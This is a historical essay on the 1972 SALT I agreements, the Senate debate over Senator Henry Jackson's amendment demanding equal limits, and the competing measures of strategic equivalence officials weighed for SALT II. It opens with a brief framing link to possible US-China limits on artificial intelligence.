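# Parity and Essential Equivalence in Cold War Arms Control, and Equal Limits for AI

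## The two arsenals and the unequal freeze of 1972

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. The first round began in November 1969 and ended on 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. One set the same limits on both countries' missile defences, while the other left the Soviet Union with several hundred more offensive missile launchers than the United States. Americans then argued about whether the second agreement was fair and whether any later treaty had to set equal limits for both sides. The United States and China would face a similar question if they tried to agree on limits for artificial intelligence.

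### The weapons and what they were for

Each country could deliver nuclear weapons to the other in three ways. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies from land, usually from an underground silo. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) flies from a tube in a submarine. A heavy bomber is an aircraft with the range to reach the other country. Negotiators called all of these delivery vehicles. For missiles, they counted launchers (silos and tubes). Each side checked the other's count with satellites and other means that didn't require access to the other's territory.

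A count of launchers leaves out much of what a missile can do. Throw weight is the useful weight a missile can carry toward its targets, including the warheads and the device that releases them. A missile with a large throw weight can carry one very powerful warhead or several smaller ones. Warheads on the same missile that can each go to a different target are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). Accuracy also matters, but how much depends on the target. A warhead can destroy a "soft" target such as a city even if it lands some way off, but it has to land close to destroy a "hard" target such as a silo, which is built to withstand blast.

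These details matter because the forces existed mainly to deter an attack by threatening retaliation. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's history from the OSD Historical Office, describes strategic parity as a condition in which either side could suffer a devastating first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. Forces of quite different sizes can meet that test. A country whose submarines would survive an attack keeps its deterrent even if the other side builds another 500 missiles, unless those missiles can reach the submarines.

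MIRVs made the test harder to meet for missiles in silos. Suppose each side has 1,000 silo missiles with one warhead each, and every warhead always destroys the silo it is aimed at. An attacker has to fire all 1,000 missiles to destroy the other side's 1,000, and has none left. With three warheads on each missile, the attacker needs only 334 and keeps 666. Real missiles sometimes fail or miss, so a real attacker would need more, but whoever strikes first still gains, because one missile can destroy several others that each carry several warheads.

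Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads, could also upset the balance. If one country protects its cities with them, the other must worry that its retaliation will not get through, and the simplest remedy is to build more missiles. The National Security Archive, a research centre at George Washington University, gives this pressure to deploy more missiles as a reason to think ABMs made the balance less stable.

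### How the Soviet Union caught up

When the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in October 1962, it had about 300 deliverable nuclear weapons and the United States had 5,100, according to John Correll's *The Decade of Détente* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013). Correll writes that the two governments drew opposite lessons from the crisis. The Soviet leaders resolved never to be in that position again and built as fast as they could. The United States halved its programme for the Minuteman, its main ICBM. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, decided that the country needed only enough weapons to inflict destruction in return for destruction. In 1965 he said he saw no indication that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as the American one.

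He was wrong about that. The US force stopped growing in 1967 at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs. A staff memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, put Soviet ICBM launchers at 900 in 1968, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016). During the talks, the Soviet ICBM total rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500, by some 200 a year, and the number of submarine launchers quadrupled. These figures come from a State Department narrative in the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

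In the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, a secret estimate from October 1972, US intelligence analysts wrote that Soviet leaders had set out to achieve at least rough parity because they had found themselves conspicuously inferior to their most dangerous rival. The analysts added that parity in this sense had no objective measure and was "essentially a state of mind". Based partly on what Soviet officials said at the talks, they thought Soviet leaders believed they had achieved it.

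The Pentagon's historians trace Nixon's decision to negotiate to the same development. Talks would have been difficult earlier, since a freeze in 1962 would have fixed the Soviet Union in a position it found intolerable. By 1969 it had much less to lose from a freeze. Nixon had promised "clear-cut" military superiority during his campaign, but within days of taking office he told reporters that he preferred the word "sufficiency". Congress would not pay to regain the old lead, and the war in Vietnam was using up the money.

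### Equal limits on defence

The American side would not limit defences alone. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger made an offer to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, through a private channel that he and Nixon had kept from senior US officials. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, the United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviets kept working on offensive limits and if new ICBM construction was frozen until those limits were settled.

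The ABM Treaty that followed was to last indefinitely and set the same limits for both countries. According to the Department of State's (1972) letter submitting the agreements to Nixon, each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with centres at least 1,300 kilometres apart. Each area had a radius of 150 kilometres and could hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, for a total of 200 of each per country. Neither side could build a defence of its whole territory or provide a base for one, and neither could develop sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based ABM systems.

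Even so, the two countries began with different defenses. The Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow but had not started one at its silos. The United States was building a site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, to protect its silos. It had not started one around Washington, and it had to abandon a second silo site in Montana. White House staff expected critics to complain of a "useless Washington defense that no one wants". The limits were still formally identical, and the trouble over unequal numbers came from the other agreement.

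### Unequal limits on missiles

The Interim Agreement was to last five years, while the two sides negotiated something more complete. It froze land-based missile forces by barring both countries from starting to build fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under way. Neither could convert a silo for a light or older missile into one for a modern heavy missile, a rule aimed at the SS-9, the largest Soviet ICBM. The wording was the same for both parties, and the text that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) gives no ICBM totals. The limits were unequal because the same rules applied to forces of different sizes.

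Submarines were another matter. A Protocol to the agreement laid down different ceilings for each country in so many words.

| Permitted under the Interim Agreement | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, built or under construction in May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 (US estimate) |
| SLBM launchers before any replacement of older launchers | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
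| Modern ballistic missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

To go from the second row to the third, a country had to retire one older launcher for each new one. The United States could reach 710 by giving up 54 old ICBMs, according to the official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement*. (The OSD Historical Office gives the American ceiling as 744, which conflicts with the Protocol and with this arithmetic.) The Soviet Union would have to retire 210 launchers to reach 950. These exchanges left the combined totals unchanged at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,358 for the Soviet Union. Correll writes of a three-to-two Soviet advantage in launchers, which fits the ICBMs alone. With submarine launchers included, the ratio was closer to seven to five.

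The Soviet total included launchers still under construction, both on land and in submarines. The CIA counted 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 SLBM launchers in operation on 1 October 1972.

### What the table leaves out

The agreement did not cover bombers. The Soviet negotiators wanted to count every American aircraft that could drop a nuclear weapon on Soviet territory, including those based in Europe, but not their own medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The White House put the US force at about 450 B-52s against roughly 190 Soviet heavy bombers. Even that comparison overstated the Soviet force, because the CIA's count of 195 included 50 tankers for refuelling other aircraft, leaving about 145 that could have carried out an attack. Later that year, US officials preparing for the next round of talks put total delivery vehicles, including bombers, at about 2,200 for the United States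 and 2,500 for the Soviet Union. Counting the bombers cut the Soviet lead from about 650 to about 300.

The agreement did not limit warheads either, and the United States was ahead in these. It was fitting MIRVs to its missiles, and the Soviet Union was not yet doing so. The new Minuteman III would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without any new silos, and each Poseidon submarine missile could carry ten. The Soviet Union was testing a version of its most common ICBM, the SS-11, with three warheads, but they could not be aimed at separate targets. US agencies disagreed about whether a three-warhead version of the SS-9 had ever been meant to hit separate targets.

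American missiles were also more accurate. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (2022), a later, fuller release of the same October estimate, gives the SS-11 a typical error of about one nautical mile, which made it useless against silos. Estimates for the SS-9 ran from 0.4 to 0.7 nautical miles under test conditions. The analysts thought the Soviets would need several times their existing number of SS-9s to seriously threaten the Minuteman force as a whole. The Soviet advantage was throw weight. One version of the SS-9 carried a single re-entry vehicle of about 13,500 pounds, and a missile that size could in time carry several accurate warheads.

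### The case for unequal numbers

Kissinger's office set out the administration's argument in the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written for the Moscow summit. The notes' main advice was to compare the agreement with having no agreement, rather than with an ideal one. The United States had no plans to build more ICBMs, and its next missile submarine could not be ready before 1978 even with maximum effort. The Soviet Union was launching eight or nine submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones in five years, while the agreement allowed 62. The freeze would therefore stop part of the Soviet programme without restricting anything the United States was actually doing, above all fitting its missiles with MIRVs.

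In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, sent to his deputy, Alexander Haig, in late May 1972, Kissinger wrote that the agreement "confers nothing that the Soviets could not have done" without it. He asked what programme its critics had ever supported that would have changed the numbers in the next five years. In his memoirs he argued that any sacrifice had been Soviet, because Moscow had to dismantle some 210 older ICBMs while the United States gave up missiles it was never going to build.

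This argument is persuasive for submarines, where Soviet production was running at full speed, but weaker for ICBMs, whose buildup may already have been ending when the freeze took effect. The briefing notes concede that the Soviets perhaps "did not intend to go above present numbers", and in October the CIA judged that the big ICBM deployment programmes of the 1960s had run their course.

The argument that uncounted American advantages made up for the Soviet lead in launchers could hold only for a time. The agreement fixed launcher numbers for five years but left both sides free to improve their warheads, where the United States led. White House staff expected critics to object that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the Americans could not catch up in missiles. In 1973 the Soviet Union tested four new ICBMs, three of them with MIRVs. The administration answered this objection by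 saying that its own new submarine would be ready as the agreement ran out and that a better treaty would have followed by then. One critic, whose testimony the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) has republished, rightly called the supporters' whole case "promissory in nature".

The Soviet government saw its higher numbers as compensation for Western advantages. On 17 May 1972 its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, stated that Britain and France had missile submarines too, and that the United States could operate its own from bases abroad. In his view the extra Soviet submarines "only partially" made up for this. The American delegation rejected the argument twice. The two governments thus signed the same unequal figures for different reasons, since the Soviet Union could say it was owed the higher numbers and the United States could say they did not put it at a disadvantage.

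Reductions to a common level had come up during the talks, but the briefing notes record that they failed, particularly because of the American lead in warheads. Because the two forces were so different, equal numbers of launchers would have given the United States a larger advantage in everything else, so it was hard in 1972 to reach an agreement that was both fair and looked equal. Kissinger defended the freeze by asking people to weigh bombers, warheads and submarines that nobody had yet built. Critics only had to point to the two columns of the table, and Senator Henry Jackson was already doing so by the day of the signing.

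## The Jackson Amendment and the demand for equal numbers

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, was liberal on most domestic questions and deeply suspicious of détente, the easing of relations with Moscow. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) that Jackson gave far more weight to Soviet advantages in land-based missiles than to American ones in submarines and bombers. Jackson knew he could not defeat the 1972 agreements, which most senators supported, so he tried to have Congress state what the next agreement should look like.

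Jackson could seek changes because of how Nixon submitted the agreements. The ABM Treaty went only to the Senate, but the Interim Agreement went to both houses as an executive agreement, to be approved by a joint resolution that senators could amend without changing the agreement itself. The House passed the resolution on 18 August by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The Senate took almost four more weeks, mostly because of Jackson. In a transcript at the Ford Library, Hugh Scott, the Republican leader and Jackson's main co-sponsor, complained that senators still could not agree on a time limit for debating the amendment.

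### The text

The resolution became Public Law 92-448. In its opening clauses, Congress endorsed parts of a declaration that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow, including a passage that based peaceful relations on "the principle of equality". After these clauses came Jackson's amendment. The Congressional Record (1972) for 14 September, the day of the final debate, shows how senators understood each part of it.

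The Jackson Amendment began by warning, as Senator Clifford Hansen of Wyoming explained it, that failure to reach a fair permanent agreement within the five years of the Interim Agreement could jeopardise the "supreme national interests" of the United States. Harold Hughes of Iowa thought some people would gladly treat this as grounds for abandoning both Moscow agreements. He added that the United States was paying for the new Trident missile submarine and B-1 bomber, so the Soviet government could claim that its own supreme interests were in danger.

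In the amendment's central clause, Congress recognises the principle of equality reflected in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and "urges and requests" the President to seek a treaty that would not limit American intercontinental strategic forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union".

The clause compares limits, so the United States could build fewer weapons than a treaty allowed and still satisfy it. Sam Ervin of North Carolina took it to mean that the country should have the right to equality if it wanted it. The clause also protects only the United States, since a treaty that gave the Soviet Union the lower limit would have satisfied it. The word "intercontinental" leaves out American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, which the Soviets wanted to count. The clause doesn't specify a unit, so "levels" could refer to launchers, throw weight or something else.

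In the last clause Congress declared that the success of arms agreements depended on a vigorous programme of research, development and modernisation. Jackson accepted changes to this clause, though he made no concessions on the central one. Jacob Javits and Charles Mathias objected that a programme "leading to" a prudent strategic posture implied that the country didn't already have one, so Jackson accepted "as required by" instead. Alan Cranston and Robert Taft, hoping the programme would one day be unnecessary, proposed adding "under present world conditions", and he accepted that too.

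The amendment did not legally bind the President, because in it Congress only "urges and requests" him to act. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and opposed Jackson, told the Senate that its votes were "not binding upon anybody" and that the President would do as he pleased.

### Equal in what?

Jackson explained his demand differently as the debate went on. Krepon kept a file of his statements, and three versions stand out.

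| Date in 1972 | What Jackson wanted to be equal | How the two sides stood |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | ICBM and SLBM launchers | United States 1,710, Soviet Union about 2,358 |
| 11 and 14 August | Launchers, taking account of throw weight | The same launchers, plus a Soviet lead of four or five to one in throw weight |
| 7 September | ICBMs, SLBMs and intercontinental bombers | United States about 2,200, Soviet Union about 2,500 |

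The throw-weight ratio comes from Hansen. It makes the August version by far the most demanding, because a treaty with equal launcher ceilings could still leave the Soviet Union with several times the American payload. Jackson did not explain how he would adjust for the difference. He might have meant fewer launchers for the side with bigger missiles, or a separate limit on throw weight. The September version was easier to meet because it included bombers, in which the United States was ahead.

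Jackson did not move steadily from one version of his demand to the next. On 14 August he also gave the loosest, which was simply the amendment's wording. His supporters differed too. Ervin told the Senate that the next negotiators must not accept permanent inferiority in any of the three kinds of weapon, which suggests a separate comparison for each. When Clifford Case of New Jersey asked whether the amendment required equal numbers of every weapon, Jackson answered that each side should keep "freedom to mix" its forces, meaning that it could divide a total among missiles and bombers as it liked.

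Jackson always insisted that only intercontinental weapons counted. He would not let the Soviets claim compensation for American aircraft in Europe, carriers in the Mediterranean or the forces of American allies. He opposed an amendment by Stuart Symington of Missouri partly because it removed the word "intercontinental".

### Technology and numbers

The administration had defended the unequal ceilings by pointing to American advantages that the agreement did not count, above all in warheads. Jackson replied, "You cannot freeze technology," as quoted in a *Baltimore Sun* editorial that the Senate majority leader placed in the Congressional Record for 11 August 1972. He argued that technology could not substitute for numbers in a permanent treaty.

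On 14 September he argued that a treaty would guarantee the Soviet Union its larger number of missiles but could not guarantee the United States its technical lead. He also said the Soviets had caught up before whenever they thought a technology important. Hansen added that the Soviets could probably deploy multiple warheads of their own within five years, and that their larger missiles could then carry more of them than American missiles could.

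The administration's own evidence helped Jackson. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, had testified that American technology was 18 to 24 months ahead. Mathias quoted this as proof of American strength, but a lead of that length might not last through a five-year agreement. Kissinger had said in June that the two-to-one lead in warheads would last through the Interim Agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. Both claims could be true, because a country that has designed a new missile still needs years to build several hundred. But they support Kissinger only for the interim period. Jackson had the better argument about the treaty he was discussing, which would not have that time limit.

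But equal launcher limits had their own weakness, because they would not have restrained American technology either. While its technological lead lasted, the United States would have had as many missiles as the Soviet Union and more warheads on them. Fulbright imagined the Soviets replying that the Americans were keeping their carriers and their bases around the world and now wanted equal numbers of missiles as well, so they must be after the ability to strike first.

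Jackson also argued that negotiators should limit what they could check. He called it absurd to suppose that the United States could know, verify and prevent improvements in the "technical reliability" of Soviet weapons. He was right that launchers were easier to verify than reliability, but even the number of launchers was disputed. In the Congressional Record for 17 August 1972, Fulbright answered press reports that Moscow had lied about its submarines. The Soviets claimed 48 modern submarines with 768 missiles, built or under construction, while American intelligence put the number of submarines in the low forties. Fulbright showed from Kissinger's press conferences in Moscow that the negotiators had known of the disagreement and had settled on a different figure, 740 missiles including 30 older ones.

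### The case for "overall equality"

Jackson's opponents also wanted equality, but defined it more broadly. Jackson described Fulbright's amendment as built on the terms "overall equality" and "sufficiency". Edmund Muskie of Maine proposed that a future treaty maintain "overall equality" in nuclear strength and guarantee that American defences were sufficient. In a longer version, he listed what negotiators should weigh: delivery vehicles, deliverable warheads, accuracy, throw weight, explosive power, reliability, geography, deployment, the ability to survive an attack and the general quality of the weapons. One side could be behind on any of these as long as the two sides were equal overall.

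Muskie reasoned that the two countries had chosen different forces because they saw their needs differently. If each insisted on matching the other in every category, both would build up wherever they were behind, so a demand for equality would speed up the arms race. He left Jackson's formula open as one option for the next talks, but objected to telling the negotiators in advance that they could not consider certain others.

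The submarine ceilings, 62 for the Soviet Union and 44 for the United States, show what he had in mind. Kissinger had told members of Congress that the Soviet Union needed three submarines for every two American ones to keep the same number on patrol, because of geography and the location of its bases. By that ratio, 62 Soviet submarines could keep as many on patrol as about 41 American ones, so the United States, with 44, was slightly ahead. But Ervin looked at the same two figures and asked who would accept inferiority on the seas.

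But Jackson had a fair objection to Muskie's longer list, which didn't say how much each item should count. He asked whether "deliverable" warheads meant those a country had before a surprise attack or those it had left afterwards. Two honest analysts could apply the list to the same forces and reach opposite conclusions about whether a treaty was equal. Hansen made this point in political terms, saying that equal limits were the only formulation the ordinary citizen readily considers.

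Fulbright went further than Muskie and denied that the numbers mattered at all. He cited figures that Robert McNamara had given Congress in 1968. Nuclear weapons with a force equivalent to 200 to 400 megatons, if they reached their targets, would kill 52 to 74 million Soviet people and destroy 72 to 76 per cent of Soviet industry. Raising the force from 400 to 1,600 megatons would increase the deaths by about half and the damage to industry by one percentage point. John Stennis, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had estimated that the missiles of ten Poseidon submarines could destroy nearly three-quarters of Soviet industry. The United States had 41 missile submarines. Fulbright called it an "absurdity" to argue about whether the country must catch up from 1,054 ICBMs to 1,618.

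These figures assume that the weapons reach their targets. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, but Ervin warned of a surprise attack and reminded the Senate of the Navy's losses at Pearl Harbor. Fulbright replied that no responsible person had suggested the Soviets could destroy 40 submarines, since they did not know where the submarines were. Hansen argued more carefully that a country relying on submarines alone could lose its whole deterrent to one unexpected breakthrough, so each part of the force had to be able to survive. His argument supports protecting silos and bombers, but it does not show that the United States needed as many launchers as the Soviet Union.

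In the Congressional Record for 3 August 1972, Senator Hubert Humphrey argued that the two sides were now roughly equal and that the Soviet Union would respond to any American attempt to regain superiority by trying to catch up again. Senator Robert Dole of Kansas thought Jackson's amendment would make American resolve clear. He cited the naval conferences of the 1930s as evidence that arms agreements fail without political will and a shared interest behind them. In 1930 Japan had accepted a formula that set ratios of warships for each power, but it came to see the formula as a British and American effort to contain it. It demanded complete equality in 1935 and walked out when the others refused. A government can come to resent a treaty that gives it the lower number, as Japan did, though Japan was by then expanding by force in China and had other reasons to leave.

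### The White House and the votes

For much of the summer the administration gave no sign of agreeing with Jackson. It endorsed his amendment only after the Foreign Relations Committee had approved the agreement without reservations. The *Sun* described the endorsement as an effort to mollify hardline critics. By then Jackson had dropped another proposal, which contained a threat to end the agreement if the Soviet Union undertook a huge weapons buildup.

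The White House supported the amendment's text but not Jackson's interpretation of it. On 9 August its press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, said that the administration did not endorse Jackson's claim that the amendment kept European nuclear forces out of the next talks, and that negotiators should settle the question. Muskie called it a blunder to endorse the text without first deciding what "intercontinental strategic forces" meant.

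Senators speculated about why the administration would support an amendment that seemed to criticise its own agreement. John Pastore of Rhode Island, the bluntest of them, said the negotiators knew they had "picked up the short end of the stick" but would not admit it in public. He voted with Jackson for that reason.

On 14 September the Senate rejected Symington's amendment by 51 votes to 38 and Muskie's by 55 to 35, then adopted Jackson's by 56 to 35. Krepon dates the Jackson vote to 11 September, which cannot be right, because the Congressional Record shows senators still changing the amendment's wording and ordering a roll call on it on the 14th. Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* also gives the 14th. According to Voteview, the Senate passed the whole resolution later that day by 88 to 2, so nearly all of Jackson's opponents voted for the text containing his amendment. The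 House accepted the Senate's version on 25 September by 308 to 4, also according to Voteview, and Nixon signed it five days later. In his *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (1972), he praised the support from both parties and did not mention the amendment.

### How a request gained force

Muskie thought that if the amendment bound the negotiators, it closed off options they might need, and if it did not, it was "meaningless" and could only cause mischief. He overlooked that negotiators could still learn from a text with no legal force what the Senate would accept.

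Congress had approved the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. A permanent treaty would need two-thirds of the senators voting, so if all 100 voted, 34 could defeat it. Jackson told the Senate on 14 September that his amendment had 43 cosponsors, and Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire added his name that afternoon. The sponsors alone were more than enough to block a treaty.

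Senators who signed the amendment could still vote for an unequal treaty, and they had just approved an agreement that many of them thought unequal. But they had accepted that agreement as temporary, and they would find it harder to excuse the same imbalance in a permanent treaty. Administration officials had also made it harder for themselves to accept such a treaty. According to Ervin, everyone who testified on the question before the Armed Services Committee said they would not accept similar limits in a permanent treaty.

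Dole expected this to help the American negotiators, who could tell the Soviets that Congress would not let them settle for less. Fulbright feared that the Soviets would conclude there was no point in negotiating. Either could happen, depending on whether the Soviet government wanted a treaty enough to accept the Senate's terms.

Jackson also influenced appointments to the American delegation, so negotiators could bring his view of equality to the talks. Senators also paid attention to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. During the debate, Pastore had cited the Chiefs' support for the submarine limits, and a treaty they opposed would have had little chance of winning two-thirds of the Senate.

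### What Jackson wanted

In Krepon's view, the Jackson Amendment served both to give the United States more leverage in the coming negotiations and to lay the groundwork for criticising whatever came out of them. Hardly anyone could vote against a text that merely opposed inferior limits, and Jackson, as its author, would then be the natural judge of whether a treaty met its standard.

Henry Atkinson's *Securing Peace* (2012), a master's thesis based partly on Jackson's papers, gives a more sympathetic account. In it, Jackson believed that only strength would deter the Soviets and bring them to agree to reductions. His words on 14 September fit this account. He hoped the Soviets would cut back their missiles as the United States had cut its planned ABM sites from four to two. He was also willing to include bombers, which reduced the gap he was complaining about, and he had given up his harsher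 proposal. But Atkinson also writes that Jackson set out to undermine détente, and someone with that aim had reason to welcome a standard that Soviet negotiators would find hard to meet.

Jackson's later conduct doesn't settle the matter. He condemned the SALT II treaty of 1979 even though it set equal overall ceilings, but he had asked for throw weight to count as early as 11 August 1972, so this was not a new condition. The stronger evidence for Krepon's reading is that Jackson left throw weight out of the amendment. Had he included it, the White House would have had to accept or reject the condition before the vote, and the negotiators would have known what he expected of them.

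## Ways of measuring equality between unlike forces

In March 1973, six months after Congress asked for equal limits, Nixon's National Security Council met to discuss U.S. aims for SALT II, the second round of talks. Kissinger said everyone agreed that equality was a basic goal, and then asked how to define it. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, he said the two sides could be equal in first-strike capability, second-strike capability, numbers of launchers and warheads, or capacity for "assured destruction".

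First-strike capability is how much of the other side's force a country could destroy by attacking first. In the extreme case, the victim could not retaliate at all. Equality by this measure is a doubtful goal, because two countries that could each disarm the other would be equal, but both would have a strong reason to fire first in a crisis.

Second-strike capability is the retaliatory strike a country could still deliver after absorbing an attack. It matters more for deterrence than the size of the country's peacetime force, but nobody can count it directly, so analysts have to make assumptions about how the attack would go, how much warning the victim would have and how well both sides' weapons would work.

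Assured destruction is a minimum standard for a nuclear force. Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht explain it in an article that Muskie put into the Congressional Record as part of *Counterforce Strategy* (1974). In 1966 McNamara had defined it as a reliable ability to do "an unacceptable degree of damage" to any attacker, even after a surprise first strike, and his staff used it to decide how large a force to buy. Forces of very different sizes can meet the standard, so negotiators can use it to show that an agreement is safe, but not to choose the agreement's numerical limits.

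Launchers and warheads were the only things on Kissinger's list that a treaty could limit by counting. Nixon also considered how the balance looked to other countries, since that affected American foreign policy.

### Counting vehicles, warheads and throw weight

Kissinger and Schlesinger, who was then director of the CIA, gave the council these figures:

| March 1973 | United States | Soviet Union |
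|---|---|---|
| ICBM and SLBM launchers under the Interim Agreement | 1,710 | 2,359 |
| Heavy bombers | 550 | 140 |
| All delivery vehicles | 2,260 | about 2,500 |
| ICBM throw weight | about 2 million pounds | about four times as much |

A count of delivery vehicles treats a B-52, a Minuteman and an SS-9 as one each. It is simple to explain, and satellites can check most of it. But it favours a country that puts many warheads on each missile, because the extra warheads do not count toward the limit. The total also depends on what officials decide to include. The American figure of 550 bombers included 110 in storage, and without them the Soviet lead in delivery vehicles grows from about 240 to about 350.

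A count of warheads shows how many separate targets a country could attack, but not how powerful or accurate the warheads are. Satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile has under its nose cone. The count in 1973 was also a poor guide to future numbers. The United States was well ahead, but Schlesinger told the council that with American technology the Soviets could fit 20 small warheads on each SS-9 and six on each SS-11, for a total of about 12,000. He thought they would more probably choose 12 and three larger warheads, respectively, which would be better suited to destroying silos.

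Throw weight captures this potential because it measures how much a missile could carry, regardless of what it carries now. It favours the side with big missiles and doesn't measure how well that side can use them. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, objected that the United States had better technology and didn't need "all that throw weight". Kissinger answered that if both sides had equivalent technology, the one with more throw weight would have more flexibility. Clements was right about the forces of 1973, but his argument depended on the United States keeping its technological lead for as long as the treaty lasted.

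Bombers complicated the measure further. Adding their heavy payloads to those of the missiles gave what Kissinger called rough overall equivalence. He did not trust the result, because he regarded missile throw weight as useful for a first strike and bomber payload as useful only for retaliation. Bombers also had to get past air defences. According to *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer 2024), the Soviet Union put 15 per cent of its military spending into air defence in the 1960s, while the United States was cutting its own. Payload on an American bomber was therefore less certain to reach its target than payload on a Soviet missile, though the Soviet spending suggests that Moscow considered the bombers a threat.

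Even after choosing a measure, officials could favour one side by where they set the limit. Kissinger's "ideal limit" was 6.5 million pounds of missile throw weight for each country. The United States could have carried out all its plans under that ceiling, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up its SS-9s. Kissinger doubted that the chief American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, could get the Soviets to agree to it.

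A common ceiling of 2,500 delivery vehicles would have been the easiest to negotiate because the Soviets were already at that level. The United States would have had the right to build up to it, but Nixon expected trouble getting money for defence from the Senate and said the right "sure is theoretical". New weapons would not close the gap either, since the Air Force planned to retire old B-52s as the B-1 arrived and would end up with fewer bombers. Kissinger therefore distinguished "real equivalence" from "theoretical equivalence", in which two countries have the same permission but only one uses it.

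### Equivalent megatonnage

Adding up the explosive power of all the warheads would exaggerate the largest ones. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield. The area inside that distance grows with the square of the distance, and so with the yield to the power of two-thirds. A warhead eight times as powerful flattens only four times the area. Analysts therefore use equivalent megatonnage, which for N warheads of Y megatons each is:

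N × Y^(2/3)

Take one missile with ten 40-kiloton warheads and another with a single 20-megaton warhead. Unclassified estimates commonly give roughly these yields for the American Poseidon and the Soviet SS-9, although the Pentagon's own history of the talks still has the Poseidon figure blacked out. The calculation runs as follows:

- Ten warheads of 0.04 megatons: 10 × 0.04^(2/3) = about 1.2
- One warhead of 20 megatons: 1 × 20^(2/3) = about 7.4

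The first missile leads by 10 to 1 in warheads but trails by about 6 to 1 in equivalent megatonnage and by 50 to 1 in plain megatons. All three ratios are correct, and a negotiator from either country could choose one that showed his own side behind.

Equivalent megatonnage is a fair guide to the damage a force could do to cities and other soft targets spread over a wide area. It overstates a huge warhead used against a small town, where much of the blast falls on empty country. It also leaves out accuracy, which matters most against silos. A common measure for hard targets divides by the square of the typical miss distance, C:

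N × Y^(2/3) / C²

Halving the miss distance quadruples the score. Getting the same improvement from yield alone would take a warhead eight times as powerful. The score is also very sensitive to errors in intelligence. American estimates of the SS-9's miss distance in 1972 ran from 0.4 to 0.7 nautical miles, so a 20-megaton version would score anywhere from about 15 to 46. A treaty could hardly limit accuracy when neither side could check it. Paul Nitze, who had served on the US delegation, called accuracy "inherently unverifiable" in *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*.

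### Survivors after an attack

Nitze complained that people who spoke of "overkill" were counting weapons in the inventory. He thought they should count weapons that were on alert, worked reliably, survived an attack and got through the enemy's defences. For silo missiles, the simplest calculation of survivors is:

S = M × (1 − p)^n

Here M is the number of silos, n is the number of warheads aimed at each silo, and p is the chance that a single warhead destroys its silo. If the Soviets aimed two warheads at each of 1,000 Minuteman silos and each warhead had a 68 per cent chance of success, about 100 missiles would survive. Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, gave the same number of survivors in September 1974. He assumed that the Soviets could land warheads within a quarter of a nautical mile of their targets.

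The formula treats the two warheads as independent, but Greenwood and Nacht, in the article Muskie submitted, point out that dust, debris and blast from the first explosion could damage or deflect the second. An attacker would need precise timing across hundreds of targets and could never rehearse the whole operation.

The formula also covers only silos. American plans in 1974 included 496 Poseidon missiles, which could carry 4,960 warheads at ten each. The submarines at sea would escape an attack on silos, so the United States would still have thousands of warheads. But Schlesinger thought the Poseidon was too weak and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. He told Kissinger it was "not a very good weapon", according to the OSD Historical Office. The United States would have plenty of surviving warheads to retaliate against cities but very few to retaliate against missiles, so an analyst has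 to decide what the weapons are for before judging whether the two sides' surviving forces are equal.

### What officials meant by essential equivalence

American officials called their goal "essential equivalence", but its requirements changed from one set of instructions to the next. On 18 November 1972 Nixon approved instructions to seek a permanent agreement based on essential equivalence in "central strategic systems", meaning ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers. As the OSD Historical Office summarises them, the agreement had to provide equal numbers of ICBMs, equal throw weight and freedom to mix. Johnson understood the throw-weight condition to cover only ICBMs, and new instructions in March 1973 did specify equal ICBM throw weight.

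By May the United States had dropped that condition. The National Security Council's *Instructions for SALT, Geneva, September 24, 1973* (1973) include the text that Nixon approved on 3 May, which called for "a high degree of equivalency" and a common ceiling of 2,350 delivery vehicles. If the Soviets agreed to adequate controls on MIRVs, the United States would now accept a ceiling only on further increases in ICBM throw weight, which could have left the Soviet lead of about four to one in place.

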